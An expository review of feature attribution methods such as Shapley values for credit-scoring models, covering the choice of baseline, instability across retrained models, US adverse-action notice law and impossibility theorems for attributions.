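Researchers disagree about whether the conditional attribution of 0.4 is a useful warning or a mistake. Chen and colleagues used US health survey data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years, and left body mass index out of the model. Body mass index still received a conditional attribution because it was correlated with inputs such as waist size. They suggest using this behaviour to detect reliance on an excluded trait. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a false alarm, since an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses the trait. The 0.4 reflects the correlation between credit history and age. Chen and colleagues acknowledge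 that a simple check of correlations would also reveal this kind of relationship.

The size of a conditional attribution also depends on which columns the auditor includes that the model doesn't read. If the file lists date of birth as well as age, each gets about 0.27, for a total of 0.53, and credit history falls from 0.6 to 0.47, even though the model hasn't changed.

The causal method gives age an indirect effect of 0.4, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. But if the proxy and the trait only share a cause, as postcode and ethnic background might, the method can attribute 0 to the trait even though the model disadvantages the group just as much.

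Asymmetric values give age 0.8. In Frye and colleagues' census example, a neural network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary methods, but the largest once age, sex, race and native country joined before everything else. About 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy were then attributable to sex, because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and hours worked. Frye and colleagues also discuss whether it is acceptable for sex to affect the prediction through some of these variables, a legal and moral question that can't be answered with a formula. An auditor who thinks it fair for hours worked to affect a prediction can let hours join first, so that sex gets credit only for what hours don't already explain.

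Fairness researchers haven't agreed on one method. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both interventional and correlation-based attributions for an audit of income predictions, and calls the choice between them "a source of controversy".

### When equally good models disagree

Correlation causes a different problem when a lender retrains its model. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of inputs by overall importance can then meet three requirements at once. Overall importance can be measured, for example, by the average size of each input's Shapley value across many people.

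- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever that model gives it more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training process might produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of inputs, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more importance to the second. For example, one model may give more importance to income and another to debt-to-income ratio.

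Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two inputs first, say income. Because it is stable, it then puts income first for every model. But one of the models gives more importance to the debt ratio, so a faithful ranking would have to put the debt ratio first for that model, which is a contradiction.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that training produces models that disagree. An appendix comparing the result with Arrow's theorem on voting concedes that requiring one fixed ranking for all models makes the task "trivially impossible". The more useful question is when training produces such disagreement. Caraker and colleagues argue that if two inputs play identical roles in the data, swapping them in a good model gives an equally good model with the importances reversed. A training process with no preference between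 the inputs will then favour each half the time.

That argument would apply equally to two unrelated inputs of exactly equal importance. Correlation lets inputs of unequal importance change places in the ranking too. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.5, reversals disappeared once the two inputs' effects differed by 0.2, where a typical effect was about 1. With a correlation of 0.99, the order still reversed 48% of the time when the effects differed by 1. The exact thresholds are doubtful because, with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the order reversed 48% of the time in this simulation but never in a second one in the same paper, a discrepancy the paper does not explain.

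### How uneven the importances become

Many credit models use gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it. If the first tree splits applicants by income, it also captures most of what a correlated debt ratio could have contributed. Later trees have less reason to use the debt ratio, so income keeps its early lead. With a correlation of ρ, the fraction of the debt ratio's information that remains is 1 − ρ², and Caraker and colleagues derive the ratio of the two importances as

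1 / (1 − ρ²)

This grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Their measurements, which count how often the trees used each input, grew much less:

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one question | Trees six questions deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

One question captures only part of the information in an input. Multiplying ρ² by about 0.6 accounts for this and brings the formula close to the results for the simplest trees. Other models behave differently. A lasso may drop one of the two inputs, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest builds its trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows.

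The paper includes 305 theorems and lemmas checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The ratio 1/(1 − ρ²) also depends on assumptions about how often boosted trees use each input. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from these assumptions, but the measurements show that real trees don't satisfy them at high correlations. The checking also exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions that informal review had missed.

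### Would the refusal notice change?

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications and trained 25 models on them. Each application had three unrelated inputs and five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason for denial depended on the model, most often because salary and bonus changed places.

That figure comes from invented data with five similar inputs, and the results on real loans are milder:

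- In German credit data, whether an applicant's job or their telephone mattered more reversed in 40% of comparisons between models.
- In data on Taiwanese credit cards, monthly bills had correlations as high as 0.95. Even after averaging importances over 25 models, the order of two of the months still reversed 16% of the time.
- In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important.

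The paper opens with the example of a credit model in which income and debt ratio might each come first about half the time. But in its simulation of those two inputs, with a correlation of 0.99, the order reversed in 8% of cases. Frequent reversals require the inputs to be similar in importance as well as highly correlated.

However, the lender used one model to refuse the applicant, and recalculating the attributions for that model doesn't change their order. Caraker and colleagues accept this. Their theorem concerns retraining and comparisons between models, so it doesn't show that the reason in a particular notice is wrong. Their claim that audits for proxies are "a coin flip" has the same limit. Two auditors may well disagree if each trains a new model, but they have no such reason to disagree if both examine the model that the lender used.

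Instability still matters to the applicant. Someone told to improve their salary may reapply a year later to a retrained model that gives more weight to bonuses. Caraker and colleagues propose disclosing the correlated inputs and an estimate of how often their order of importance reverses, with advice to treat the inputs as interchangeable. To find groups of correlated inputs, they average importances over 25 or more models, a method they call DASH, and report ties where the order isn't reliable. A refusal notice might then describe income and debt ratio as "jointly the primary risk factors".

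That describes how the lender's training process tends to behave better than a ranking from a single model does, but it could be false as the reason for one refusal. If the lender used a lasso that kept income and dropped the debt ratio, the debt ratio had no effect on the applicant's score, and the other 24 models never scored anyone. The lender should give the reason from the model it used, and could add that an equally accurate model might have put the debt ratio first.

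## The choice of baseline, and how credit law handles it

Even when a lender explains the model it actually used, the main reason for a refusal can depend on whom it compares the applicant with. The lender whose formula is 2 × income in thousands + 3 × years of credit history gave its applicant 92 points, for an income of 40 and 4 years of history. Suppose its average applicant has an income of 55 and 5 years of history, for a score of 125. Applicants who barely passed the 110-point cut-off average an income of 42 and 9 years of history, for a score of 111.

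| Compared with | Points short | From income | From credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| Applicants who just passed | 19 | 4 | 15 |

Income accounts for 91% of the first gap and 21% of the second, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The difference comes from the lender's other customers, not from how a method divides up interactions, because the formula is additive. On average, the people who apply earn much more than this applicant but have only slightly longer histories. Those who are only just approved earn about as little as the applicant does, and make up for it with long histories.

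*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats this dependence on the baseline as correct, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. It is a fault only if someone leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as the one true attribution. A lender that told the applicant "income was 91% of the reason" would be doing both.

### Finding someone to compare with

Some attribution methods are meant to use a baseline that carries no information, such as an all-black picture for a model that reads images. Loan files have no obvious equivalent, since an income of zero counts heavily against an applicant. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an attribution. A few very high earners could raise the average income of this lender's applicants to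 55 while half of the applicants earned less than 45. Someone with an income of 45 and 5 years of history scores 105 and is refused, so a lender that used the median would be explaining how one unsuccessful applicant differs from another.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) gave up the search for a neutral baseline. They drew on psychologists' findings that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and concluded that the person who wants the explanation should choose the contrast. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they would compare it with the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay.

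They tried this on a model of LendingClub loans with five inputs. The model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts 15% of applications. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 when the baseline was all applicants, and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was accepted applicants only. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution with both baselines, at 0.10 and 0.11. The main reason therefore stayed the same, but the number of reasons worth mentioning rose from two to five.

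A badly chosen comparison group can produce a nonsensical explanation. In another test, Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low chance of having a high income. One existing method, which draws comparison values evenly from each input's whole range, attributed nearly all of the low prediction to the person's lack of capital gains. Over 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains either, but a value drawn this way is almost never zero.

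Once the lender has a group, it can compare the applicant with each member and average the results, or average the members into one profile and compare the applicant with that. The two methods give the same answer for an additive formula, but not for the lender that multiplies income by years of history. Suppose two people just passed with a score of 400, one with an income of 20 and 20 years of history, the other with 50 and 8. Their average profile, 35 and 14, scores 490, 90 more than either of them.

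| The applicant (40 and 4, score 160) compared with | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person (20 and 20) | +240 | −480 | −240 |
| Second person (50 and 8) | −60 | −180 | −240 |
| Average of the two comparisons | +90 | −330 | −240 |
| Average profile (35 and 14) | +45 | −375 | −330 |

The average of +90 also hides that income counted against the applicant in one of the two comparisons. Merrick and Taly found a more extreme case in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals because positive and negative values cancelled out, yet it had the largest attribution of any input in over 60% of the comparisons. An average also needs enough comparisons to be reliable. With 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average attribution ran from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain.

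Choosing "applicants who just passed" as the baseline still leaves open which of them to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and looked at a declined applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their revolving credit (such as credit card limits). When they compared the applicant with 50 people drawn at random from those who had just passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap between them. When they instead used the just-passing people whom the model's decision trees sorted most like the applicant, revolving credit contributed most. These people had delinquency histories closer to the applicant's and used 27% of their revolving credit on average.

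Sudjianto and Burakov write that "neither choice follows from the Shapley allocation rule". The random draw shows what most sets the applicant apart from people who pass. The matched draw largely removes delinquency from the comparison by design, but it shows how people with similar delinquencies passed anyway.

### Points, risk or refusal

The lender also has to decide whether to explain the points, the risk of default they represent, or the refusal itself. Suppose 110 points means a 10% risk of default, and every further 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. The applicant's 92 points then mean a risk of about 17%. The table gives Shapley values for each choice, with income first, and treats each comparison group as a single average person.

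| What the lender explains | Against the average applicant | Against applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in points | 30, 3 | 4, 15 |
| Extra risk, in percentage points | 9.9, 1.0 | 1.6, 5.9 |
| Refusal | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The shares hardly change when the quantity being explained is risk instead of points, but they change a lot when it is the refusal. The average applicant has 15 points to spare, so the lower income alone would take them below the cut-off and the shorter history alone would not. The Shapley value therefore attributes the whole refusal to income. People who just passed have only one point to spare, so either shortfall alone would get them refused, and the Shapley value splits the refusal evenly. With a baseline this close to the cut-off, a shortfall of 2 points looks as important as one of 15.

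When the comparison group is mixed, the main reason can depend on whether contributions are measured in points or in risk. For example, the applicant might be compared with three approved applicants, one with an income of 120 and 4 years of history, and two with an income of 40 and 18 years. On average, the applicant is 53 points short on income and 28 on history, but income accounts for 5.7 percentage points of risk and history for 8.4. The high earner's 160-point lead over the applicant counts for less in risk because it can't reduce a 17% risk by more than 17 percentage points.

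Averaging causes a similar problem when a method fills in a missing input. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default) are equally likely to be 0 or 4, which correspond to risks of 50% and 98%. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a risk of 88%, but the average risk is 74%.

Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, prefer log-odds because lenders typically fit their models on that scale. That reason is sensible for a modeller but matters less to an applicant, who is more likely to care about the refusal, or about the risk if it sets their interest rate.

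### The duty to give principal reasons

US lenders have had to make these choices for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for some. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to include the principal ones.

In its official commentary, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons, such as "age of automobile", even when their connection to creditworthiness is unclear. It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

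Whether a factor was a principal reason depends on which average the applicant is compared with, and the commentary allows two. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum.

| | Income points | History points |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 80 | 12 |
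| Average, applicants who just passed | 84 | 27 |
| Average, all applicants | 110 | 15 |

These are the comparisons at the start of this section. The leading reason is credit history by the first method and income by the second, so the lender can lawfully put either one first. It can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to "either of these methods". Because similarity to one of them is enough, the lender has a wide choice of methods when the two disagree.

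With only two inputs, the lender could name both. If a scorecard has thirty inputs and the notice has space for four reasons, the choice of comparison group could decide which reasons the applicant is told. The rule against leaving out a principal reason doesn't prevent this, because a factor that is principal by one method may be minor by the other.

The applicant has little chance of noticing the choice of baseline. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It doesn't have to name the comparison group either. In the running example, the lender could write just "length of credit history", without disclosing that the applicant's history was only a year shorter than the average applicant's.

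Order matters more under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that uses a credit score in refusing someone credit must disclose the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four, in order of importance. The Act's definition of key factors refers to their effect on the score but doesn't specify a comparison group for measuring that effect.

### Models without points, and officers without scores

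Both of the commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a points system. When inputs interact, a factor has no separate score to compare with an average, so a lender needs a substitute. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one. They group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, and compare the applicant with a single approved profile. They then use the Shapley value to divide the difference in log-odds among the factors, and the factors with the largest contributions become the principal reasons.

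Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identified the standard for a good notice that this procedure implies. The standard involves replacing the applicant's details with the approved profile's, a few factors at a time, in many combinations. A notice ranks highly if the score improves most when the replacements include many of the factors it names. They showed that, for notices of a given length, this standard produces exactly the bank's ranking. They argue that the mathematics can't justify the ranking by itself, and that a lender needs reasons based on the notice's form and purposes and the rules on its content. This seems right, since the Shapley axioms take the approved profile as given.

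Shanklin and colleagues consider only refusals that follow automatically from a model and its cut-off. In the running example, an officer also read the file. If the 92 fell in a gray band and the officer then refused, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment, and still advises no more than four in total. The officer's reasons must relate to factors the officer actually reviewed, but the commentary does not specify a comparison group for choosing among them. The applicant could therefore receive one list in which some reasons came from a calculated comparison with other applicants and others from the officer's account of the file.

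### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB twice explained how the duty applied to complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders owed applicants the specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complicated for them to identify those reasons. As the law firm Cooley summarised it in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender that can't give those reasons may be breaking the law by using the model at all.

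Under the second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the Bureau's sample forms if it wasn't the real reason. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender thought that profession predicted low earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

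This requirement for specific reasons limits how a lender can label a factor it has already chosen. It doesn't help the lender choose between income and credit history in the running example, since both labels are specific and both describe inputs the model scored. The 2023 circular doesn't discuss comparison groups.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The practical effect is limited, because the 2023 circular described itself as a statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements, and it took its central rule from Regulation B's notes on the sample forms, which say that ticking "the closest identifiable factor" is not enough. Lenders lost the Bureau's view of how it would treat particular cases, such as the one about a profession.

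A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed Regulation B. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it removed all references to disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the duty to send notices, the ban on treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the commentary's provisions on reasons.

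### Choosing a baseline by its purpose

The law allows several baselines, so perhaps a lender should choose one based on why the applicant needs the explanation. The purposes usually suggested are contesting a mistake, improving the chances of approval next time and detecting discrimination.

Suppose the file is wrong and the applicant really has 10 years of history, so the correct score is 110, which passes. The comparison with people who just passed lists history first, which might prompt the applicant to check it. The comparison with the average applicant attributes only 3 points of 33 to history, so on a longer scorecard history could drop off the notice. The first comparison is more useful here partly by luck, because if the mistake had been in the income figure, the comparison with the average applicant would have been more useful. The values themselves would be more helpful to someone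 looking for errors. An applicant can check "We recorded 4 years of credit history" against their own records without any baseline.

People who narrowly passed are a natural comparison for an applicant who wants to do better next time, because they are the nearest successful cases. Merrick and Taly compared a B+ with an A− for the same reason. But the comparison doesn't show the quickest route to approval. Credit history accounts for most of the gap, yet a better-paid job could get the applicant past the cut-off years sooner than improving that history would.

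Detecting discrimination may require a much broader comparison group. Suppose a lender takes 15 points off anyone from certain postcodes, where a fifth of its applicants live. The penalty puts someone from one of those postcodes 12 points (15 × 4/5) behind the average applicant, but no points behind successful applicants from the same postcodes, who lost the same 15 points. A lender that always compared applicants with the most similar successful ones could therefore apply the penalty without it appearing in its notices, perhaps unintentionally.

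A baseline can therefore suit a purpose, but the lender sends only one notice, and the law gives that notice several purposes. The 2023 circular listed preventing and identifying discrimination, helping people to improve their credit and allowing them to correct mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues find both an anti-discrimination and an educational purpose in the history of the Act. If the four reasons come from a comparison with people who just passed, they may teach the applicant something useful but conceal the postcode penalty. A comparison with all applicants may reveal that penalty, but the applicant may then work on the wrong thing.

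The purpose of a credit notice therefore doesn't determine a single correct baseline. This doesn't show that the choice is arbitrary, because a lender could give reasons under more than one baseline. It might write, "Compared with everyone who applied, your income was the largest shortfall. Compared with people who just passed, it was your length of credit history." The applicant would then know what each reason meant, and a regulator could check both statements against the lender's records.

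Merrick and Taly recommend letting the applicant choose the comparison group. This would fit the principle even better, but the notice usually arrives before the applicant has asked anything. So in practice the lender chooses, and it may prefer the group that makes its decision look best.

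## What an attribution score does and does not imply

Suppose the lender names its comparison group and then reports "income: −13, credit history: −7, guarantor: 0". Even if the lender calculated these numbers correctly, they don't imply that a higher income would have helped, that the guarantor made no difference, or that income mattered more than credit history, though an applicant would probably conclude all three.

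### Would a higher income have helped?

The −13 and −7 are the Shapley values from the earlier worked example, in which the reference applicant scored 120 and the real one 100. There the natural conclusion was right, because the applicant would have scored 116 with the reference income. But another model can produce exactly the same attributions:

| Details taken from the real applicant | Score, earlier model | Score, other model |
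|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
| Income | 110 | 90 |
| Credit history | 116 | 96 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the other model, income changes the score by −30 if it is added first and by +4 if it is added second, which again averages −13. History changes the score by −24 if added first and by +10 if added second, which averages −7. The two notices would be identical, but under the other model, replacing this applicant's income with the reference income would have lowered the score from 100 to 96.

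Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods can't avoid this kind of ambiguity. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate pieces, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its piece were the whole model. The Shapley value and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

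The reason is easiest to see in a model f that uses only income. Completeness then fixes income's attribution at f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline, and the slope of f at x doesn't come into it. Suppose the applicant has an income of 40 and a score of 92, and the only reference applicant has an income of 50 and a score of 105. Income gets −13 under all three of these models:

| From an income of 40 to 45, the score | Score at 45 | Effect of earning 5 more | Score at 50 |
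|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 98.5 | +6.5 | 105 |
| Stays level | 92 | 0 | 105 |
| Falls | 82 | −10 | 105 |

The attribution can also change while the effect of a raise stays the same. If the first model's output rose as before up to an income of 45 but then fell to 80 at an income of 50, income's attribution would be +12, and earning 5 more would still add 6.5 points.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes someone outside the range of changes the user cares about, as it does here if the applicant is asking about incomes between 35 and 45. The second is that the lender's model comes from a class rich enough that a model's behaviour inside that range does not restrict its behaviour outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any number, there is a model that behaves that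 way and for which the input's attribution is that number.

An auditor who sees only the attribution can't reliably tell whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant, because a rising model and a falling model can both produce −13. If the auditor answers "rising" 70% of the time on seeing −13, they will be right 70% of the time for the rising model and 30% for the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever rule the auditor uses, its worst success rates on the two kinds of model can't add up to more than 100%, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

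Knowing something about the model helps. If the lender can guarantee that the model's score never falls as income rises, the third model in the table is impossible, but the second is still possible. Knowing the applicant's income and the baseline doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes both are known.

This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real attributions mislead people. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, then moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded which direction gave the higher output. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case, such as taking the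 gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

The experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the test took a higher attribution as evidence that raising the input would raise the output. That inference fails even for the lender that adds up points. Its formula gives an income of 40 an attribution of −20 against a reference income of 50, although every extra thousand adds 2 points. An attribution is negative whenever someone is below the reference on an input that raises the score, so the test would give the wrong answer for roughly half of all inputs in a simple additive model. This may be why integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each input's minimum, since no case can then fall below it. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the test because published studies read attributions this way, but an applicant who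 knows that their income is below the reference would read the −20 correctly.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, provide evidence from lending that doesn't depend on the sign. They trained models on public loan data and listed for each refused applicant the four inputs with the largest attributions, as a lender might in a notice. They checked whether any feasible change to one of those inputs alone would have led to approval. For a simple model of home-equity credit, 77% of the lists based on SHAP contained no such input.

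Part of that failure was unavoidable, because only 41% of the refused applicants could have got approval by changing a single input. Another 37% needed to change two or more, and the remaining 22% couldn't have got approval through any feasible change. But SHAP identified a useful input for only 23% of refused applicants, so it missed nearly half of those who could have got approval by changing one input.

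Some of the models also behaved like the third one in the table. In another dataset, the only change in income that would have got approval for an applicant earning 4,100 a month was a drop of at least 581. An applicant using 99% of their available credit would have got approval at 66% but not at 55%.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. An auditor might ask whether the output ever changes by more than 1% when an input moves by up to 5%. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, the auditor can try random values in that range and calculate the chance of having missed such a change. In their example with ten inputs moving together, about 20,000 runs of the model detect such a change over 90% of the time. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one input. The lender in the running example needs only one run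 to find out what the model would have output for an income of 49.

### Did an input that scored zero matter?

An applicant whose income equals the reference income of 50 thousand gets an attribution of 0 for income, whatever the formula. This does not mean that income has no effect on the applicant's score, since another 10 thousand would still add 20 points.

This mistake occurs in serious research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. Some of those rules may have had no effect, but the Shapley values don't show that.

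*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes a model that checks the contrast in photographs of people. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the photograph if the result is too small. When the two are equally bright, the squared difference is at its minimum, where its slope is zero. Gradient-based methods therefore attribute 0 to every pixel, although darkening the background would get the photograph accepted.

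An input can also get a score of zero because its effects cancel out. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a model with two inputs that can be restated as loan pricing. Borrowers with a guarantor pay 1 percentage point above the standard interest rate. Among those without one, renters pay 1.5 points above it and homeowners pay 0.5 points below it. The four kinds of borrower are equally common, and the borrower whose rate is being explained rents and has a guarantor.

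| What we know about the borrower | Average points above the standard rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Has a guarantor | 1 |
| Rents | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning about the guarantor raises the average by 0.25 if we learn it first and lowers it by 0.25 if we learn it second, so the guarantor gets a score of 0 and renting gets the whole 0.25. But this borrower would have paid the same rate as a homeowner, and would have paid 1.5 points without the guarantor. A notice that listed renting as the only reason for the rate would leave out the guarantor, which is the only one of the two facts that changed it.

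The two inputs are independent here, so the conditional and interventional value functions agree, and neither avoids the problem. The sudden jumps between rates don't cause it either. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model whose output changes without jumps, and the input that determines the output still gets a score of 0.

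### Does the larger score mark the more important input?

Retraining can reverse the ranking of two correlated inputs, but a ranking can also mislead with a single model and uncorrelated inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) works through a program with four yes-or-no inputs. The program outputs 1 if the first input is no and exactly one of the other three is yes, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, all four inputs are no, so the output is 0.

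Changing any one of the last three inputs to yes would change the output to 1, but changing the first would have no effect, because the output is 0 whenever the last three are all no. The last three inputs are therefore the only minimal set that guarantees the output, so Marques-Silva and Huang call them relevant and the first input irrelevant.

To calculate the Shapley values, we let every combination of unknown inputs be equally likely and average over the orders of joining:

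| Number of other inputs already known | Average effect of the first input | Average effect of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3/16 | +1/16 |
| 1 | +1/4 | +1/24 |
| 2 | +1/4 | −1/12 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Shapley value (average of the rows) | +0.172 | −0.120 |

The third and fourth inputs get the same value as the second. The irrelevant input therefore has the largest attribution of the four, because it matters a good deal when some of the others are unknown. The bottom row shows the effects when everything else is known, which is the actual case, but the Shapley value gives that row only a quarter of the weight.

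Checking the signs of the values prevents a misreading here, but not in general. The first input's positive value means it pushed towards 1, so nobody should read it as a reason for the output of 0. But Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 programs that take four yes-or-no inputs and don't always give the same answer, with 16 cases for each. In about 1% of cases, an irrelevant input had a larger value than a relevant one with the same sign.

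If we ignore signs, the figure is about 10% of cases. Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise that 62% of the programs have at least one such case, which sounds much worse. An irrelevant input had the largest value in fewer than 0.2% of cases. These figures don't estimate how common the problem is in credit models, since lenders don't pick their models at random from every possible program. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of inputs, but doesn't show how common it is in models that people use.

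A more basic objection is that the two approaches measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate this and answer that an irrelevant input should have no importance on any reasonable view. They also point out that someone who changes as few inputs as possible to reverse an output never changes an irrelevant one. But Shapley values can still accurately describe the gap they divide. Renters in the pricing example do pay more than the average borrower, and someone comparing groups of customers might want to know that.

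### Scores based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function, which they blame for the problem. Their function gives a group of inputs the value 1 if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the same output whatever the other inputs are, and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, the user can choose how close two outputs must be to count as the same. Shapley's formula then divides a total of 1 among the inputs, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that an input gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the pricing example, the guarantor gets 1 and renting gets 0. In the program with four inputs, the first gets 0 and the others get a third each.

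The repaired scores don't need a baseline, but they depend on which values count as possible. The lender with the formula 2 × income + 3 × history and a cut-off of 110 refuses the applicant with an income of 40 and 4 years of history. If a history can be as long as 10 years, neither input alone guarantees a refusal, so each gets 1/2. If the lender's form records 9 years at most, an income of 40 guarantees a refusal, because the score can't exceed 107. Income then gets 1 and history gets 0.

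That zero is also easy to misread. History is "irrelevant" in the sense that the applicant can pass without changing it, but a longer history would still have made passing much easier. With 9 years of history, this applicant would have needed an income of only 41.5 instead of 49. The repair also loses an attractive feature of attributions, which is that they give the size of each contribution in points. A score of 1/2 is no longer a number of points.

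The exact scores are also harder to calculate. Létoffé and colleagues proved that finding them is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling the orders in which inputs can be added. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so a set of inputs that passes might still fail for someone outside the sample.

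In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets and found "essentially no correlation" between them, but their figures are more mixed. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, the average was 0 for a dataset of handwritten digits and 0.84 for one of iris flowers. The choice of value function affects the ranking, but how much depends on the model and the data.

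### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues proved that no attribution method can always indicate a useful change and also be robust, meaning that a small change in someone's details doesn't cause a large jump in the explanation. They treat an attribution as an arrow, in which a positive number means raising an input and a negative number means lowering it. The arrow's length doesn't matter, but it can't be zero if a useful change is within reach.

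Suppose a lender has one scheme for loans of up to 10 thousand and another for loans of at least 20 thousand, and refuses every amount in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to 6 thousand. Laid out from left to right, their options are:

| Amount requested, in thousands | Just over 10 to 14 | 14 to 16 | 16 to just under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would lead to approval | Asking for less | Asking for less or for more | Asking for more |
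| Arrow | Negative | Either, but not zero | Positive |

From left to right, the arrow must change from negative to positive somewhere in the middle column. If it changes gradually, it passes through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though two changes would work. If it jumps past zero instead, two applicants whose requests differ by one unit of currency get opposite advice.

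The theorem applies however a method calculates the arrow, so it covers more methods than Bilodeau and colleagues' result does. But the problem it identifies is more local, arising around the points where the best direction switches. There, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before usefulness, which seems right for someone who wants a loan. They suggest that an explanation could list several directions instead of one. An applicant who asked for 15 thousand would then learn that both 10 and 20 thousand were acceptable, and so would someone who asked for slightly more.

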